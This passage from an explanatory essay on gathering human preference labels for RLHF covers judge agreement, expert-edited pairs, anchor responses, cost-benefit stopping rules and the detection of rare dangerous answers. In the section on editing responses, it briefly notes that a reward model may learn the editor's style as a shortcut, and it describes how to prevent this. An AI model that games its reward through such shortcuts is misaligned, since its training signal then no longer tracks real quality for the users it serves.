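Narrow questions can also produce agreement without accuracy. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), an AI judge decided three times whether a response met a criterion. Any two of its verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but for criteria that some responses met and others did not, agreement was 86% to 90.5%. These figures measure the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the instructions made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

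*JudgmentBench* (2026) found that, for every model tested, comparing outputs directly worked better than scoring them against a detailed list of criteria. The study used outputs of three quality levels. When GPT-5.4 applied the list, better outputs earned more points but also lost more to deductions, so the average totals barely differed, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 from the lowest level to the highest. Comparing two responses on each criterion is different from adding up points, but the same problem could arise if a team chooses the wrong criteria or weights.

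### Editing one response

If the team knows which difference it wants to teach the model, it can make pairs that differ only in that way. For example, an expert corrects a wrong dose in a reply and changes nothing else, and the team pairs the original with the correction. The team then knows which response is better, and the label can't reflect length or tone. A second expert should check the correction without knowing which version is which.

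Editing takes longer than choosing, and if the edited version always wins, a reward model may learn to recognise the editor's style as a shortcut. The team can prevent this by also making edits that damage a good response, and edits that change only the wording, which are labelled as ties. The pairs are still near-duplicates in most respects, so they suit a reward model better than DPO.

### Linking rounds with reference responses

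To see whether new candidates are better or more varied than old ones, a team needs a scale that stays fixed from round to round. Essay assessment can keep the scale fixed with anchors, which No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions* describes as scripts whose scores are already known and stay the same in a new session. Judges compare the new scripts with the anchors as well as with each other, and the software places all of them on the anchors' scale. The company used this method to put the work of six schools on one scale, and judged two mock exams together to see whether pupils had improved. Schools can also add ready-made sets of anchors to their own assessments, and these span the range of scores for a year group, according to No More Marking's *How to add public anchors to an in-house task*.

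The company has also used a method called equating, which takes less work. *Measuring primary writing* (Christodoulou, 2020) explains that the company placed the 2019–20 results on the previous year's scale by assuming that each year group had the same distribution of scores as the one before. That assumption may be reasonable for successive groups of pupils, but it makes no sense for successive versions of a policy, because it would mean assuming that the policy had not improved and that the spread of its responses had not narrowed.

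Linking could work for preference data if the team keeps reference responses for each prompt, since comparing responses to one prompt doesn't place responses to another on the same scale. The team might choose 200 prompts, write or collect five reference responses to each, and gather enough labels to fix their scores. In every round, labellers would compare the policy's new responses with references of similar quality. With 2,000 of these labels, the standard error of the policy's average position would be about 0.05 logits, not counting variation between the sampled responses.

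References also show when the labellers have changed. Suppose the original labellers chose the better of two references 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2 logits. If new labellers choose it only 73% of the time, the implied gap is 1 logit. If the policy's responses also appear closer in quality than before, the change in labellers may be the reason.

The reference set needs regular additions. Once the policy is 4 logits better than the best reference, it wins 98% of their comparisons, and each label carries only 7% of the maximum information. The team then has to add better references and link them to the old ones. Every link adds some error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.05 logits, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.15 logits. People's expectations of a good answer may also change, and the old scores would then no longer mean the same thing.

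Comparing each response with a reference won't settle a near-tie, because finding the gap between two responses this way would take about four times as many labels as comparing them directly.

### When more labels are not worth their cost

If the responses are equally good, a team that waits for certainty may never stop. Gray and colleagues propose stopping when the expected agreement on a pair passes a threshold. They measure agreement from 0% for an even split to 100% for unanimity. With unlimited labels, a pair with a gap of 1 logit would reach 46% agreement, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 only 5%. A threshold of 95% would require a gap of about 3.7 logits. The measure is useful for finding disputed pairs, but using it as a stopping rule would keep judges working longest on pairs that can never pass the threshold.

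A better rule compares the cost of more labels with the value of a better choice. Suppose a team has to choose between two responses with a gap of $\Delta$ logits, and an improvement of 1 logit is worth as much to it as $v$ labels cost. Choosing the better response instead of the worse is then worth $v\Delta$. Without any labels, the team has an even chance of being right. If the majority of $n$ labels is right with probability $P_n$, the net benefit of buying them, measured in labels, is

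$$v\,\Delta\,(P_n - \tfrac12) - n$$

The next table gives the number of labels that makes this as large as possible.

| Value of 1 logit, in labels | Labels to buy for a gap of 1 | For a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 41 | about 80 |
| 100,000 | 59 | about 940 |

If a logit is worth 100 labels, the team should collect nine labels on the wider gap, which raise the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 93%. On the narrow gap of 0.1, a single label adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance of gaining a tenth of a logit, so the team should toss a coin. The first label there is worth collecting only if a logit is worth more than 400 labels. At very high values per logit, the near-tie warrants many more labels than the clear pair, whose winner is soon known. Even then, the team would collect fewer than the 1,080 labels needed for a majority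 vote that is right 95% of the time.

In practice the team doesn't know the gap, so it has to work from an estimate. Let $m$ be the estimated lead of the favoured response and $s$ the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. If a further batch of labels would by itself have a standard error of $e$, its expected value is approximately

$$v\left[u\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{u}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{m}{u}\right)\right], \qquad u = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

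where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability. The quantity $u$ measures how far the new labels are likely to move the estimate. The formula combines the chance that they will change the choice with the amount gained if they do. The team stops when no affordable batch is worth more than it costs.

Suppose 20 labels have split 11 to 9 on a pair from a set with a spread of 0.3 logits. Taking that spread into account, the estimated lead is 0.09 logits with an uncertainty of 0.31. Another 20 labels would improve the choice by about 0.03 logits on average, so they are worth collecting only if a one-logit improvement is worth more than about 600 labels. If 20 labels had instead split 15 to 5 on a pair from a set with a spread of 1 logit, another 20 would almost never change the choice, and would be worth collecting only if a one-logit improvement were worth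 more than 100,000 labels.

Jayasinghe and colleagues use similar reasoning to choose the next pair of essays, predicting how much one more comparison would improve the ranking. They also note that SSR gives no natural stopping point, so assessors have to set the number of judgements in advance. Their calculation could provide one, but looking only one judgement ahead can end the labelling too early. For example, when the votes stand at 11 to 9, one more vote can't change the majority, but 20 more might.

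For RLHF, the value of a choice depends on how often it recurs. Knowing which of two particular replies about a presentation is better is worth very little. A general choice between warmth and brevity affects millions of conversations, so even a gap of 0.1 logits may be worth thousands of labels, each on a different prompt. A team can stop labelling one pair or one kind of difference and continue the project. It can record the pair as a tie, move the budget to prompts where responses still differ, and keep labelling a small random sample in case the responses change.

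### Rare but serious errors

One objection to this rule is that a small average gap may hide a serious problem. Suppose two policies write equally good answers about medicines, except that one recommends a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 answers. Labellers always notice the mistake and otherwise choose at random. The safer policy then wins 50.05% of comparisons, a gap of 0.002 logits. Under a rule that values a correct choice in proportion to the gap, the team would stop at once, even though the error might kill someone.

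The objection is right about the value. The team should replace $v\Delta$ with the cost of the harm multiplied by how often it occurs, and that may justify a great deal of work. But collecting more forced choices between random answers would be a very inefficient way to identify the safer policy. By the majority-vote formula, doing so with 95% confidence would take about 2.7 million comparisons, because random choices between equally good answers would far outnumber the few choices that matter.

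Allowing ties helps greatly, because if labellers call every ordinary pair a tie, the dangerous answers stand out, and 3,000 comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one. An expert checking the riskier policy's answers one by one for dangerous doses would also need about 3,000, or about 150 if the team can find prompts on which the error occurs once in 50 answers. Finding no error in 3,000 answers from the other policy would not prove it safe, since a policy that errs once in 1,000 answers would give that result about 5% of the time.
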